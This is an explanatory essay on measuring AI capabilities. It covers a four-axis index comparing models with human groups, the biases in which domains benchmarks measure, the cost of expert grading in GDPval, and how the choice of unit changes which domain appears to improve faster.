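No single scale can rank both people and models on the same tests, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four scales. As of late August 2026, models were above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge. They were level with skilled generalists on long tasks carried out as agents, and had probably passed the average person but not experts on abstract puzzles.

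Only 6% of the possible test results were available, so the analysis relied on extra assumptions, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The analysis also projected that models would reach expert level on puzzles by spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in September suggests they got there sooner.

### Weak areas get the fewest measurements

The average benchmark scores behind most of these analyses probably overstate how good models are at work in general. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models' performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for areas where progress is about to happen. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, yet the benchmarks METR used hardly test their main skills.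 Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would create some bias in the other direction.

This bias persists because human grading is expensive. In GDPval's first round, experts made nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about a working year of expert time. A program can cheaply grade a new model on thousands of mathematics problems, so developers measure mathematics at every release and open-ended work much less often.

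Even with equally frequent measurements, scores in different domains share no unit. OpenAI's results for two successive models show how much this matters:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Points gained | Share of failures removed | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 | 11% | 47% |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 83.0% | 84.9% | 1.9 | 11% | 15% |

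Mathematics improved more than four times as fast when measured in points, about three times as fast in odds, and no faster by the share of failures removed. None of these is the correct measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to other scales. Elo ratings give only the chance of beating an opponent, and the intervals on a capability index depend on the assumptions of its statistical model.

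Time horizons are hard to compare even though they are all measured in human working time, because they depend on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In the MIT study it falls slowly, so a small overall improvement greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. That length doubled every 2.7 months. For METR's tasks, Mertens and colleagues cite a decline four times as steep. With that slope, the same improvement in the odds of success would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

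### Which predictions the data support

Models' capabilities are more uneven than people's, and the speedup that came with reasoning models is clearest in mathematics and programming. Both findings fit the predictions of Wei and Karpathy. The MIT study and GDPval contradict the simplest version of the argument, that models hardly improve at work without a verifier, at least for the tasks they cover. Models could still be improving more slowly at such work, since the choice of unit can determine which domain appears to improve faster.

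Verifiability is also a poor predictor of where the gaps are. Some of the largest gaps were between tasks that software can grade, such as coding and operating a desktop, and several of these closed within a year or two. Differences in training data and investment can explain this pattern, though a usable check may have made the investment worthwhile.

Ord's prediction that ungradable abilities will level off near the top of the human range has not been tested. A GDPval score close to 100% would show only that a model reliably matches the work of one professional per task. Patwardhan and colleagues designed the benchmark so that a strong model's work can replace the professional's as the standard for comparison. Comparing each generation of models with the last would show whether quality keeps rising, as long as experts can still tell which of two pieces of work is better.
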